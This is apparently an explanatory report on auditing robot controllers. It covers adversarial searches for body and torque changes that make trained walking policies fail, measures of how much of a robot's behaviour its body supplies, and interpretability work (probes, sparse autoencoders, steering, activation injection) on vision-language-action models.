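With four digits, the robots could still only go left or right, so they sorted the digits into two groups. Their average accuracy ranged from 57% to 72%, depending on the grouping. This is weak evidence of recognition, because some groupings separate one digit from the other three. If the test contained equal numbers of each digit, a robot that always went the same way would score 75% on those groupings.

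An auditor who looked for a controller in these robots would find none, and might wrongly conclude that they can't respond to pictures. Each sensor square follows a rule linking light to movement, and together these rules could reasonably be called a controller spread through the body, but an auditor who has only a file of network weights wouldn't find them there. Commercial robots are unlikely to recognise digits with their bodies, but some have simpler mechanisms of this kind, such as a clutch that slips when an arm meets resistance, and these don't appear in the weights either.

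### One circuit, two jobs

Other experiments keep the network and change what it is connected to. Izquierdo and Bührmann (2008), in *Analysis of a Dynamical Recurrent Neural Network*, evolved a small simulated circuit for two tasks. The circuit makes a body with a leg walk, and it makes another kind of body follow a chemical gradient. An auditor who had only the circuit couldn't tell which of these the robot would do, because that depends on the body.

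Activations don't always answer such questions either. Candadai and Izquierdo (2018), in *Multifunctionality in embodied agents*, evolved a circuit that also performs two tasks, this time in much the same body. The simulated robot is a disc that moves left and right, with seven sensory rays pointing ahead. It has to catch falling circles and avoid falling lines in one task, and balance a pole attached to its centre in the other. The best circuit has only two neurons between the sensors and the motors. It scored 95.8% on the first task and 95.4% on the second, although it received no signal identifying the task and its connections never changed.

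Candadai and Izquierdo recorded the circuit's activity during both tasks. For part of the time, the activity of the two middle neurons and the motor neurons was almost exactly the same whether the robot was tracking a circle or balancing the pole. An auditor who recorded only those neurons during that period couldn't have told which task the robot was doing.

The activity of the sensory neurons would have distinguished the two tasks, since the circle lay on one ray and the pole swung across others. The match also lasted for only part of each task. Such a close match seems much less likely in a VLA with billions of parameters. Still, the experiment shows that the same internal activity can accompany different behaviour, so an auditor who finds a familiar pattern also needs to check what the robot is sensing and doing at the time.

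### Searching for the worst body

In *Adversarial Body Shape Search for Legged Robots*, Azakami, Kera and Kawamoto (2022) looked for small changes to the body that would stop a robot with a trained network from walking. They used three standard simulated robots: a two-legged walker that moves in two dimensions, a four-legged robot called Ant, and a humanoid. They used reinforcement learning to train a separate network to make each robot walk, rewarding speed and staying upright and penalising effort.

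Azakami and colleagues then froze the networks and searched for harmful bodies by a method called differential evolution:

1. The program creates a group of altered bodies, 14 in the case of the two-legged walker. It changes the length of each body part by a different random amount, up to a limit such as 5%.
2. To create a new candidate, it takes the most harmful body so far and adds a scaled difference between two others. It then mixes the result with one of the existing bodies.
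3. The frozen network walks 50 times in the new body and 50 times in the existing one. The program keeps whichever body earns less reward.
4. The program repeats this for the whole group, over 100 generations.

The search needs at least 70,000 simulated walks for the two-legged walker. It does not use the network's weights, so it would work on a network the developer keeps secret, as long as the auditor can run it.

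The search found length changes of at most 5% that cut the two-legged walker's reward by 82%. The most harmful body had a right thigh 4.8% longer than normal and a left thigh 4.7% shorter. If the thighs were normally 40 centimetres long, they would differ by almost 4 centimetres. In the simulation, this walker lost its balance and fell.

Ant lost 60% of its reward under the same limit. It normally pushes itself along with its right front and left back legs. The search mainly lengthened those two legs, which made the body pitch back and forth. Changes in thickness had no significant effect on Ant. The humanoid was the most fragile of the three, and changes of only 1% in either length or thickness significantly reduced its reward.

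Otomo, Kera and Kawamoto (2022), in *Adversarial joint attacks on legged robots*, changed the strength of the joints but kept the body shape. They multiplied the torque at each joint by a fixed factor, simulating motors stronger or weaker than those the network was trained with. The four-legged Ant's reward fell sharply once the changes could reach 30%. At 50%, the most harmful combination altered three legs strongly and left the fourth almost unchanged, which unbalanced the robot. The humanoid's reward didn't change even at 50%.

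| Simulated robot | Lengths changed by up to 5% | Thicknesses changed by up to 5% | Joint torques changed by up to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | Reward down 82% | Smaller loss than for length | Not tested |
| Ant | Reward down 60% | No significant effect | Large loss from 30% |
| Humanoid | Large loss, from 1% | Large loss, from 1% | No change |

The humanoid could cope with a 50% change in torque but not with a 1% change in length, though the two results come from different networks trained with different rewards. The torque experiment rewarded the humanoid more for staying upright and less for speed. Otomo and colleagues suggest that it became robust because it fell so often in training that it learned how not to fall.

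The search may also have missed torque changes that would make the humanoid fail. The humanoid has 17 joints and Ant has eight, so there are many more combinations to try, and differential evolution did about as well as random search on the humanoid. An auditor should therefore be more confident in the failures these searches found than in the humanoid's apparent robustness to torque changes.

Like a success rate, reward is an imperfect measure of danger. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* that a robot's reward often depends mostly on performance, such as how accurately it keeps to a requested speed. They therefore designed their search to look for falls and collisions.

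### Training on many bodies

The networks that failed on lopsided bodies had learned to walk on a normal one. Developers can instead vary the body during training. Chiappa, Marin Vargas and Mathis (2022) did this in *DMAP* with four simulated robots, including an Ant and a two-legged walker. At the start of each training run, the program randomly changed the lengths and thicknesses of body parts by up to 10%, 30% or 50%. The researchers then tested each network on 100 bodies not used in its training.

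A simple network that received only the robot's current state, such as its joint angles and speeds, did well when the changes to the body were small. With larger changes, it did worse than a network that also received the body's exact dimensions. DMAP, which Chiappa and colleagues designed, doesn't receive the dimensions but infers what sort of body the robot has from its recent movements and commands. Overall, it did about as well as the network that received the dimensions. In a related experiment, about half a second of movement contained enough information for this inference.

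DMAP's average reward on Ant still fell as body parts varied more, from 2,240 with variation of up to 10% to 1,623 at 30% and 960 at 50%. The network that was given the exact dimensions lost about as much, so most of the decline probably isn't due to poor estimates of the body. Some of the bodies may be harder to walk with, and learning to control so many different bodies is also harder.

Chiappa and colleagues also removed DMAP's information about the body after training. At the 50% level, the two-legged walker's reward fell from 743 to 341, and Ant's only from 960 to 881. The same part of a network can therefore matter much more on one robot than on another. Ant has four legs and is naturally more stable, which may explain the difference.

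An auditor could inspect the network by running recordings from long-legged and short-legged robots through it and checking whether its internal estimate of the body changes. If the estimate stayed the same, the auditor would have found a fault without any rollouts. Even if the estimate changed, the robot might still fall, because the network also has to respond to it correctly and the motors have to be strong enough to carry out the response.

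These results are compatible with those of Azakami and colleagues, because one experiment averaged over random bodies and the other searched for the worst one. A network that does well on 100 random bodies may still fail on a body that such a search would find.

### Trials on real robots

The body-shape, torque and DMAP experiments all took place in simulation. Shi and colleagues ran a worst-case search on controllers for ANYmal, a four-legged robot, and tested the results on the real robot. One of the controllers had been used in a mission of the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an underground robotics competition, and was among the most robust available at the time.

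Shi and colleagues trained a second network to make the robot fall. The second network could send awkward speed commands, add small errors to the robot's estimate of its own tilt and, in simulation, push the robot. The researchers kept these disturbances within limits based on experience in the field, but the disturbances could still destabilise the controller on flat ground.

In a simpler example, they let the second network push a simulated robot towards one side only, with a force of up to 100 newtons in each direction. They then retrained the walking controller to withstand those pushes. When they allowed pushes towards either side, a newly trained attacker made the robot fall again, mostly by pushing towards the side the retraining hadn't covered. An auditor therefore has reason to test for similar faults after a developer fixes one.

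The attacks on the real ANYmal went through its sensors and commands and left its body unchanged. Zha and colleagues' trials on unfamiliar arms provide better hardware evidence about a fixed network on a changed body. The trials used current networks, and the changes were realistic because buyers do put existing networks on new arms.

Arm swaps identify the cause less precisely, however, because a new arm can differ in its geometry, motors, gripper and appearance on camera all at once. The simulated swap from ALOHA to ARX arms was more controlled, but the arms still looked different in the images. To separate these causes, researchers would have to change one thing at a time, as Azakami and colleagues did with length and thickness.

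### From the worst body to the likely ones

When the same network walks on one body and falls on another in the same surroundings, the change of body must have caused the difference. This is the main strength of experiments that keep the network fixed. Changing the network can change the behaviour too. Candadai and Izquierdo also tried different circuits in the same simulated disc, and those that had evolved only to balance the pole were no better than random circuits at telling circles from lines. Neither kind of result measures how much the body contributes to the behaviour.

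A worst-case search also doesn't measure how often a failure will happen. In the most harmful body for the two-legged walker, both parts of the right leg were at least 3.8% too long and both parts of the left leg at least 3.8% too short. If manufacturing errors were independent and spread evenly between −5% and +5%, each part would have a 12% chance of being at least that far off in that direction, and all four errors would occur together in about one robot in 5,000. Smaller differences might also cause falls, so the true failure rate could be higher.

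The errors may not be independent, though. If a repair shop fits a longer leg on one side, both parts of that leg are too long at once. Azakami and colleagues mention corrosion, deposits and dents as possible causes of a change in shape, but these would rarely make a thigh 5% longer, whereas a spare part from another model easily could. Shi and colleagues similarly criticise the torque experiment because extreme failures of joint torque are uncommon in practice.

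Manufacturers could supply much of the missing information by measuring limbs and motors when robots leave the factory and again after a year of use. Auditors could then test the network on bodies that occur in practice and use a worst-case search to set limits for repairs, such as the largest acceptable difference between the left and right legs.

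## Measuring how much of a behaviour the body supplies

If changing a robot's leg length makes it fall over, its body clearly matters to its walking, but the fall doesn't show how much the body contributed. Researchers who try to quantify this contribution usually call it morphological computation, meaning the part of a behaviour that comes from the body and its surroundings and can't be attributed to the controller. They disagree about how to calculate it, and some object to the word "computation".

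### Whether bodies compute

Müller and Hoffmann argue in *What Is Morphological Computation?* that a well-designed body rarely takes over calculations that the brain would otherwise have to do, though roboticists often describe it that way. They divide the usual examples into bodies that make control easier, bodies that make perception easier and bodies that actually compute.

A gripper made from a bag of ground coffee is easier to control. The bag flows around an object, then a pump sucks out the air and the grains lock together. The gripper can hold a steel spring or a raw egg without sensing what it is holding, so its controller only has to press the bag down and switch on the pump.

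The spacing of the light-sensitive cells in a fly's eye makes motion easier to detect. As the fly moves forward, objects beside it cross its field of view faster than objects ahead. The cells are closer together at the front, which compensates for this difference, so the fly can use the same motion-detecting circuit across the whole eye.

Müller and Hoffmann say that a body computes only if somebody encodes a problem in its physical state, lets the physics run and decodes the answer. The coffee gripper doesn't meet this condition, because its whole purpose is to hold the egg and nobody decodes an answer from the bag. They also think it is misleading to say that such bodies save the brain work. A gecko, for example, can climb walls because of the fine structure of its feet, and no brain, however large, could keep it on the wall with ordinary feet.

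The strongest case for real computation comes from Hauser, Ijspeert and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Theoretical Foundation for Morphological Computation with Compliant Bodies*. They simulated bodies made of masses joined by springs. An input signal pushes on the body, and a simple readout adds up the current lengths of the springs:

y(t) = w₁L₁(t) + w₂L₂(t) + … + wₙLₙ(t)

Here L₁ to Lₙ are the spring lengths, w₁ to wₙ are weights and y is the output. Training adjusts only the weights, which then stay fixed, so that y follows a chosen function of the input. A weighted sum has no memory and only scales and adds the spring lengths, yet these devices reproduced complicated functions of past inputs, so the springs must supply the rest. They provide memory because they are still moving from earlier pushes, and complexity because their response isn't proportional to the push.

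In this method, which engineers call reservoir computing, a fixed, complicated system transforms a signal, and training adjusts only the readout. Müller and Hoffmann report that later versions fed the output back into the springs and generated rhythms for four gaits of a four-legged robot, and that other researchers extended the method to a real silicone arm in a water tank. An auditor with only the weights couldn't tell what such a device computes, because the same weights attached to different springs would compute something else.

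Miłkowski (2018), in *Morphological Computation*, accepts that spring networks compute but sees nothing special in this, since people have also built computers from vacuum tubes and gears. Miłkowski argues that in other cases the body makes a calculation unnecessary rather than performing it. For example, a female cricket's ears respond mainly to sounds between 4 and 5 kilohertz, the range of the male's song. A robot with an ordinary microphone would need a calculation to filter out other sounds, but if it has a copy of the cricket's ears, no part of it does that calculation.

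Rorot (2022), in *Counting with Cilia*, argues that Müller and Hoffmann's test assumes one philosophy of computation, in which a machine computes only if somebody interprets its states. On a rival view, which Miłkowski also holds, a mechanism computes if its function is to process information, whether or not anyone reads the result. On that view, a fly's eye computes just as a spring network does, so the last two of Müller and Hoffmann's classes merge. Rorot also denies that a passive walker is an example of control, because it is no more regulated than a billiard ball rolling down a slope.

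An audit should measure the body's causal share, or how far the body determines what the robot does next. The auditor can do this without settling whether the body computes. If the bag of a coffee gripper hardens with age, the gripper may start to crush eggs, whether or not the bag computed anything. Miłkowski also regards measuring the benefit of the body as the difficult and significant problem.

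### Two measures from the loop

Zahedi and Ay (2013), in *Quantifying Morphological Computation*, propose measures that don't require anyone to count calculations. They use three quantities:

- W is the current state of the world, by which they mean the body and its surroundings.
- A is the command that the controller sends.
- W′ is the state of the world one step later.

The robot's body and surroundings determine p(w′|w,a), the probability of each next state w′ given the current state w and the command a. This would equal p(w′|w) if commands had no effect, and p(w′|a) if the current state had no effect. Zahedi and Ay measure how far the real robot's distribution is from each of these.

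To compare the robot with one whose commands do nothing, they average ln[p(w′|w,a) / p(w′|w)] over everything the robot does. The result is the conditional mutual information I(W′;A|W). It is the amount by which learning the command reduces uncertainty about the next state, for an observer who already knows the current state. The same calculation with p(w′|a) gives I(W′;W|A), the amount that the current state adds for an observer who already knows the command. The two measures are

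MC_A = 1 − I(W′;A|W) / ln|W|

MC_W = I(W′;W|A) / ln|W|

where |W| is the number of possible world states. Since ln|W| is the greatest possible uncertainty about the next state, dividing by it puts both measures on a scale from 0, for no contribution from body and surroundings, to 1, for the greatest possible contribution. MC_A starts at 1 and subtracts the effect of the commands, whereas MC_W counts the effect of the current state directly.

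The result depends on where the auditor measures A. If A is the network's output, the low-level controller counts as part of the world, and a safety limit in its software adds to the share credited to the body. If A is the motor current, that software counts as part of the controller.

A gripper that is open half the time and closed the other half is enough to test the measures. It has two states, so ln|W| is ln 2 nats, or one bit.

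If the commands are random and the gripper always obeys them, so that W′ = A, the current position gives no information about the next one, while the command determines it. I(W′;A|W) is therefore ln 2 and MC_A = 0. Once the command is known, the current position adds no information, so MC_W = 0 too. If the gripper has jammed, so that W′ = W, while random commands keep arriving, the next position depends only on the current one and both measures are 1.

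The measures disagree if the gripper has jammed and the network always commands the position it senses, so that A copies W. MC_A is then 1 because the command adds no information for an observer who knows the position, while MC_W is 0 because the position adds no information for an observer who knows the command.

The two measures disagree in the opposite direction if the command means "switch" or "stay". The next position is then W XOR A, which is 1 when exactly one of the current position W and the command A is 1. If W and A are random and independent, neither predicts the next position alone, but together they determine it. Each adds a full bit of information once the other is known, so MC_A = 0 and MC_W = 1.

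| Gripper | MC_A | MC_W | What predicts the next position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys random commands | 0 | 0 | The command |
| Jammed, random commands | 1 | 1 | The current position |
| Jammed, commands copy the position | 1 | 0 | Either one |
| Switches or stays, random commands | 0 | 1 | Only both together |

### Why nobody can always assign a share

When commands copy the position, no formula applied to the recordings can distinguish a behaviour caused by the body from one caused by the network. A working gripper whose network always commands its current position would produce the same recordings as the jammed gripper, because W, A and W′ are always equal in both. The auditor would have to send an unexpected command and see whether the gripper moves.

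Zahedi and Ay also derive formulas that estimate the effect of a command without such an intervention. These formulas need recordings in which the same sensor reading sometimes leads to different commands, and recordings from many networks don't meet this condition.

For the gripper that switches or stays, there is no answer to what share of the behaviour the body supplies. The balancing pole is similar. Its controller changes the tilt at each step by the gain k times the motor's strength b, and a product can't be divided into percentages due to each factor. An auditor can still find out what happens to the pole when b doubles, which is often more useful than a percentage.

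MC_A would also be 1 if the gripper moved at random whatever its position and command, because the commands would add nothing, even though the body would determine nothing either. *Evaluating Morphological Computation in Muscle and DC-motor Driven Models of Human Hopping* (Ghazi-Zahedi, Haeufle and colleagues, 2015) points out that the measure also fails for deterministic systems. When the command is a fixed function of the current state, an observer who knows the state also knows the command, so MC_A is always 1. It would be 1, as if the body did all the balancing, even for a pole that falls as soon as somebody switches off the controller.

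Ghazi-Zahedi and Rauh (2015), in *Quantifying Morphological Computation based on an Information Decomposition of the Sensorimotor Loop*, respond by splitting the information about the next state into four parts:

I(W′;(W,A)) = shared + unique to W + unique to A + synergistic

Shared information is available from either the state or the command. Unique information is available from only one of them, and synergistic information only from both together. In each row of the gripper table, the single bit falls into a different part. MC_W is the sum of the part unique to W and the synergistic part, which is why it equals 1 for the gripper that switches or stays. Ghazi-Zahedi and Rauh propose using only the part unique to W as the body's contribution.

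The information unique to W is the smallest value of I(W′;W|A) among all probability distributions that match the data in how W relates to W′ and how A relates to W′. The relation among all three variables may differ from the data. For the gripper that switches or stays, W′ is unrelated in the data to W alone and to A alone. The same is true of three independent fair coin flips, so they are among the distributions considered, and their I(W′;W|A) is 0, the lowest possible value. The body's unique contribution is therefore 0, and the whole bit is synergistic.

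This removes the contradiction but doesn't identify causes. For the jammed gripper whose commands copy its position, the bit counts as shared and the body's unique contribution is 0, although the jam alone keeps the gripper in place. Ghazi-Zahedi and Rauh acknowledge that they measure correlation. To measure the causal share, an auditor still has to interfere with the robot, for instance by adding small random changes to its commands in a safe test area.

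All of these measures need data from a running robot or a simulation of one. The weights determine how likely each command is for a given sensor reading. They don't contain p(w′|w,a), which depends on the body, or how often the robot gets into each state. Two robots with identical weights can therefore have different values of MC_W, and an audit of the network alone can't calculate either value.

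The complete state of a real robot and its surroundings is rarely available, so Zahedi and Ay also give versions that use sensor readings in place of W. These are easier to apply but leave out anything the sensors don't detect. If a joint flexes and recovers between two camera images, its contribution doesn't appear in a calculation based on those images.

### Hopping legs, wheeled robots and a springy ankle

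Ghazi-Zahedi and colleagues applied MC_W to three simulated legs that hop on the spot to the same height. The first has a realistic muscle, whose force depends on its length and speed in a complicated way. The second has a simplified muscle, whose force changes in proportion to its speed. The third has an electric motor and a controller that makes it retrace the path of the realistic muscle. The researchers divided each variable into 300 steps and reported the results in bits, without scaling them to lie between 0 and 1.

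| Leg | MC_W in bits | Equivalent number of next states |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic muscle | 7.219 | 149 |
| Simplified muscle | 4.975 | 31 |
| Electric motor | 4.960 | 31 |

The last column converts bits into a number of equally likely states. Because the models are deterministic, MC_W is roughly the uncertainty that remains about the next state once an observer knows the command. This is like guessing among 149 states for the realistic muscle and 31 for the motor.

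By this measure, the body contributes 31% less in the motor-driven leg than in the leg with the realistic muscle. Both legs follow the same path, so an auditor couldn't have found the difference by watching them hop.

The body's contribution also changes during each hop. In the air it is the same for all three legs, since only gravity acts on them, and it drops when they land. In the leg with the realistic muscle, it then rises to its highest value as the leg compresses, while in the motor-driven leg it stays below its value in the air. An average over the whole hop does not show these changes, and for a robot near people the moments of contact matter most.

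Part of the gap between muscle and motor may come from the controllers' sensors. The motor's controller receives position and speed, while each muscle's controller receives only force. A command based on more information can reveal more about the current state, and MC_W excludes from the body's contribution anything the command already reveals. But the two muscles have the same sensor, so sensors can't explain the gap between the muscles.

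Langer and Ay (2021), in *How Morphological Computation shapes Integrated Information in Embodied Agents*, compared the body's contribution with activity inside the controller. Their simulated two-wheeled robots drive round a track until they touch a wall. Two straight feelers at the front detect contact but not distance. The controller has only two units, and the researchers calculated good driving strategies directly instead of training it.

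Langer and Ay varied the length of the feelers from 0.5 to 2.75 units and measured the body's contribution with the sensor version of MC_W. They also measured the controller's integrated information, which here is the extent to which each of its units depends on what the other was doing a moment earlier. This quantity comes from a theory of consciousness, but they used it only as a measure of complexity. With longer feelers, the body contributed more and the controller's integrated information was lower.

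The rest of the experiment is evidence against estimating the body's share from activations by looking for a network whose units interact very little. Integration was highest in the robots with the shortest feelers. The controller had almost no effect on the wheels in these robots, because they reacted through a direct connection from feelers to motors. When Langer and Ay cut the link from the controller to the wheels, integration still fell as the feelers grew. An auditor who finds complex activity in a network therefore also has to check whether that activity reaches the motors.

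A larger contribution from the body wasn't always an advantage. The robots survived best with feelers between 1.25 and 2.25 units long, but the body's measured contribution kept rising as feelers got longer than that. Very long feelers touch a wall most of the time whatever the robot does, so each reading is of little use to the robot even though it predicts the next one very well.

For these calculations, Langer and Ay recorded 20 million sensor and motor values for each feeler length, from robots with two on–off sensors. A robot with cameras has far too many possible sensor readings for this method, so its auditor would have to choose a few quantities that matter for safety, such as hand speed and fingertip force, and measure the body's contribution to those.

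In *Softness is Something You also Need! Why Compliance Helps Control*, Bonsignorio, Barletta and colleagues (2026) modelled a passive walker's leg as an upside-down pendulum, described by its tilt and how fast the tilt changes. A second version has a springy ankle, so it is also described by the ankle joint's angle and speed. With the same limit on total energy, both versions can reach exactly the same combinations of tilt and tilt speed.

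The two legs don't occupy those combinations equally often. A springy ankle holds some of the energy and leaves less for the leg, so in states chosen at random the leg tends to be closer to upright and moving more slowly. The leg's average share of the energy limit falls from a half to a third. Bonsignorio and colleagues then calculated a complexity score that rises as the leg's states become more spread out. It was 11.935 for the rigid leg and 9.865 for the springy one, a drop of 17%. They suggest that a springy ankle may leave the controller with a simpler task, but note that the score doesn't measure the controller's computing time, memory or energy use.

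The result is weak evidence about softness, because the states are sampled evenly from everything the energy limit allows rather than recorded from a walking machine. This kind of sampling also makes the spring's stiffness cancel out of the calculation. An almost rigid ankle would produce the same drop as a soft one, since the drop comes from adding any joint that can store energy.

### How much the body supplies in current robots

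None of these experiments involved the large networks that companies now put into robots. Hoffmann and Patni (2025), in *Embodied AI in Machine Learning*, argue that such robots are only weakly embodied. They reviewed systems from 2022 to 2024 and found that the large model produces almost all of the behaviour, while the body does little more than carry out the model's plans.

Hoffmann and Patni's main evidence is the form of the commands. In one well-known family of models, each command consists of seven numbers: three for the gripper's position, three for its orientation and one for how far it is open. Each number can take 256 values. The commands don't include the arm's joints or the forces between the robot and the things it touches. The models send 3 to 10 commands a second. Hoffmann and Patni think one network can control very different robots because the interface reduces each robot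 to a gripper that moves through space.

It is fairly plausible that a network-only audit would reveal most of what such a robot does when it moves through empty space, because a stiff arm goes where the command puts it. This is much less plausible when the robot touches something. Suppose the 256 position values span one metre, so that neighbouring values are about 4 millimetres apart, and the network places its target one step below the surface of a table. If the low-level controller and arm together behave like a stiff spring of 10,000 newtons per metre, the gripper presses on the table with about 39 newtons. At a soft setting of 500 newtons per metre, it presses with about 2 newtons. If a hand lay on the table, the same command could be harmless or painful, depending on the stiffness.

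When the network's command leaves out the body, the body and the low-level controller determine how much force the robot applies. An auditor worried about crushed fingers therefore learns less from the network when embodiment is weak in this way.

The simulated swap from ALOHA to ARX arms also limits Hoffmann and Patni's claim. The network was the kind they describe, a large model meant for many bodies, but its success rate fell by more than half on the new arms. The body still affects behaviour, even if the interface hides it from the network. Hoffmann and Patni expect this kind of problem, since they argue that a shared network benefits each robot less as the robots become more varied.

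Newer systems send commands several times faster than the ones they reviewed, but Google's 2025 system still takes about a quarter of a second to turn a camera image into commands. During that delay, the robot's reaction to an unexpected contact comes from its motors, its low-level controller and any flexibility in its joints.

The description fits learned walking least well. Hoffmann and Patni exempt networks that learn by trial and error in a single body, which they consider much more embodied. A typical walking policy sends targets for individual joints, so its commands work only for legs of a particular shape and strength. For example, the simulated walker fell after small changes in leg length.

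Large models now control walking too, as Google's newest model moves both the legs and the hands of a humanoid. Hoffmann and Patni suggest that the large model in such robots output only a speed and a direction, and that low-level controllers move the legs. An audit of only the large model would then leave out the controller that keeps the robot upright.

Robots that handle soft objects give mixed evidence about how much the body contributes. In 2026, humanoids folded towels and made beds in unfamiliar homes. Cloth slides, stretches and drapes according to its own physics, so much of the result came from the cloth and the fingers. But an industrial robot folded T-shirts without any folding data from its own arms, so that skill evidently didn't depend much on one particular pair of arms. This independence is what we would expect from Hoffmann and Patni's account.

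Developers have begun to add touch to large models. Hoffmann and Patni point out that touch data depend heavily on the hand and the type of sensor, and that the internet has no stock of such data. A network that relies on touch is therefore likely to be more closely tied to one hand than a network that relies on cameras.

In soft robots, the body can do part of what looks like the network's job. In *Backpropagation through Soft Body*, Tomioka, Inoue and colleagues (2025) trained a small network together with a simulated body of masses, springs and dampers. The network only receives a picture of a handwritten digit and sets the starting positions of the masses. The body then springs back from those positions, and training adjusts both the network and the body until the central mass traces the digit.

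Tomioka and colleagues compared the trained network's outputs with the body's movements and found that the movements separated the digits more clearly, especially 5, 7 and 8. The body was therefore doing some of the recognition, which an engineer might have left to the network, as well as drawing the digit. In another task, the robot had to produce a signal that depended on earlier inputs. The network had no memory, so the motion of the springs provided all of it.

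This robot exists only in simulation, and its task is very different from folding laundry, but an auditor who examined only its network would still misjudge its behaviour. The network's outputs for some digits overlap, so the auditor might predict mistakes that the robot doesn't make. Moving the starting position of a single mass could also turn a drawn five into a six, so similar outputs don't guarantee similar movements.

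## What has been learned by looking inside robot networks

If large models produce almost all of a robot's behaviour, as Hoffmann and Patni argue, the inside of the network is a sensible place to look for faults. Since 2025, researchers have applied tools from chatbot research to VLAs. Much of this work uses two public models. OpenVLA has 7 billion parameters and outputs its actions as tokens. π0.5, from Physical Intelligence, has about 3 billion and combines a vision-language model with a separate action expert. Many of the tests use LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated tabletop tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate.

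### Reading a network's activations

A VLA divides its input into pieces such as image patches and words. Every layer of the network has a list of activations for each piece, about 1,000 to 4,000 numbers long in these two models. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, because the network has to represent more things than there are numbers in the list, so it spreads each thing over many numbers.

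The simplest tool is a probe, a small formula that researchers train to detect a fact in the activations. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, used probes to test whether VLAs register the type of instruction they receive, such as a normal one, an empty one or one beginning with "don't". Probes identified the type with over 99% accuracy in the late layers of every language-reading model tested. But when the researchers told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 runs. Probes show that information is present but not whether the network uses it, so an auditor who relied on this probe might wrongly conclude that the robot obeys "don't".

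A sparse autoencoder needs no list of facts in advance. It rebuilds each list of activations, x, as a sum of learned directions:

x̂ = b + α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₘuₘ

Here x̂ is the reconstruction, b is a constant, each direction uᵢ is a feature and αᵢ is how active that feature is. In a common version, training minimises the squared difference between x and x̂ plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the α's. The penalty keeps most features at zero for any one input. Researchers hope each active feature stands for one thing, such as the gripper holding the bowl.

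In a chatbot, researchers can often tell what a feature represents by looking at the words it makes more likely. A feature that promotes "Paris", "Rome" and "Madrid" is easy to name. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, explain why this is harder for robots. A VLA outputs movements, and a movement of four millimetres to the left could belong to pouring, wiping or backing away. Its meaning becomes recognisable only after many more steps have gone right. Checking a proposed name also takes a lot of work, because researchers have to run the robot to see whether changing the feature has a meaningful effect.

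Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, therefore began with a fixed list of concepts, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next". A simulator can label every frame with the concepts that are true in it. They named a feature after a concept only if the concept was true at least 90% of the times the feature was active, and the name had to pass the same test on new recordings. For OpenVLA, the new recordings included a task that had not been used to train the autoencoder or choose the names. Many names passed, while single neurons and random directions in the same network produced none.

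This result is more hopeful than an earlier one by Swann and colleagues, who classed at most one feature in ten as general and found that the rest responded to a narrow set of scenes or episodes. Ahmed and colleagues think the results differ because Swann and colleagues averaged the activations over all the pieces of a frame before training the autoencoder. Their explanation is plausible, but the two groups also used different tests, and a feature can match a concept reliably while covering only a few of the situations in which the concept is true.

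### Editing speed and height

Researchers test whether a network uses a feature or neuron by changing its activity, which they call steering. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, did this with single neurons. In one part of each layer, the output is a sum

f₁(x)w₁ + f₂(x)w₂ + … + fₘ(x)wₘ

where the vectors w are fixed and the input x determines how strongly each one counts. Häon and colleagues converted each w into a list of the tokens it makes most likely. Many of the neurons still favoured related everyday words after robot training. The team picked groups of neurons whose words had to do with, say, slowness, and held their f values at a constant while the network ran.

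In simulation, OpenVLA moved the gripper about 28% further on average with the "fast" neurons held active than with the "slow" ones. Häon and colleagues then tested π0-FAST, a relative of π0.5, on a UR5 arm, after training it on demonstrations at various heights and speeds without labelling the height or speed of each. The "low" neurons made the arm carry a toy penguin lower and the "slow" neurons made it move more slowly, but the "high" and "fast" neurons made no clear difference. Randomly chosen neurons had little effect, and adding a word such as "low" to the instruction worked less well than editing the neurons.

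The height result comes from real movements, with ten runs for each version. For the speed result, the team calculated all the edited actions at each step but let the arm carry out only the unedited ones, so that they could compare versions fairly. This shows that the edit makes the network output commands for slower movement, but not how the arm would behave after several slow steps in a row.

Ahmed and colleagues found that holding a named feature at a high value usually did what the name suggests in OpenVLA, but the same kind of edit in π0.5 moved the arm along the expected axis in the opposite direction. In OpenVLA, the share of steps in the named direction rose from at most 25% to at least 92% for 12 of 14 movement concepts. In π0.5, editing a feature that is active when the arm is about to move in the +x direction cut the share of such steps from 36% to 6%.

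An auditor who predicted the edit's effect from the name would have been wrong about π0.5, but could have avoided the error without a rollout. Ahmed and colleagues calculated how a small change in the activations alters the action, and this calculation also gave the reversed sign.

Edits can also change a movement without spoiling the task. In simulation, Jin and colleagues multiplied single features in π0.5's action expert by 1.5. Two of these edits raised the peak height of a carried bowl by 6.1 and 7.2 centimetres, and the robot still succeeded in all 30 trials with the first edit and all 20 with the second. One of the two features came from the researchers' ranking of important features, but the other was picked at random, so the ranking wasn't needed to find a useful one.

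The effects of switching off features varied widely. In π0.5's action expert, switching off one highly ranked feature cut average success from 96% to between 0% and 15%, depending on the layer and the ranking. In its vision-language part, switching off one feature made almost no difference. Those features may still matter, because Grant and colleagues found signs that these networks store the same concept in several features. An auditor who switches off a feature for "person nearby" and sees no change therefore can't conclude that the robot ignores people.

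### Replaying one task during another

Grant and colleagues also recorded a network's activations while it did one task successfully, then started it on another task in a different scene. At every step, they overwrote some of its activations with the recorded ones. If the activations stood for a general idea such as "pick up the cup", the robot might apply it to a cup in the new scene. If they stood for a particular path, the robot would follow the path from the old scene.

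Grant and colleagues overwrote layers 16 and 17 of π0.5's action expert with activations recorded during another task. The robot followed the recorded task's path in 99.6% of 1,968 simulated episodes and completed the task in front of it in 2.6%. Random activations of the same strength also made the robot fail, but they pushed it towards the recorded task no more often than chance. The researchers conclude that the network has learned "coordinate-bound motor programs", movements tied to fixed places in the workspace rather than to the objects there.

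They repeated the experiment on a UR10e arm, with one task that puts a soft toy in a bowl and another that stacks blocks. Injected activations made the arm do the recorded task in 26 of 26 runs in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. The arm never did this without injection. The team then moved the recorded task's object 10 to 15 centimetres. In 50 of 50 runs with injection, the arm still went to the old position and released there. If another block was there, the arm picked it up, and otherwise it closed on empty air.

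The effect was weaker in some other models:

| Model | Followed the injected task | Completed the task in front of it |
|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 99.8% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4% | 5.0% |
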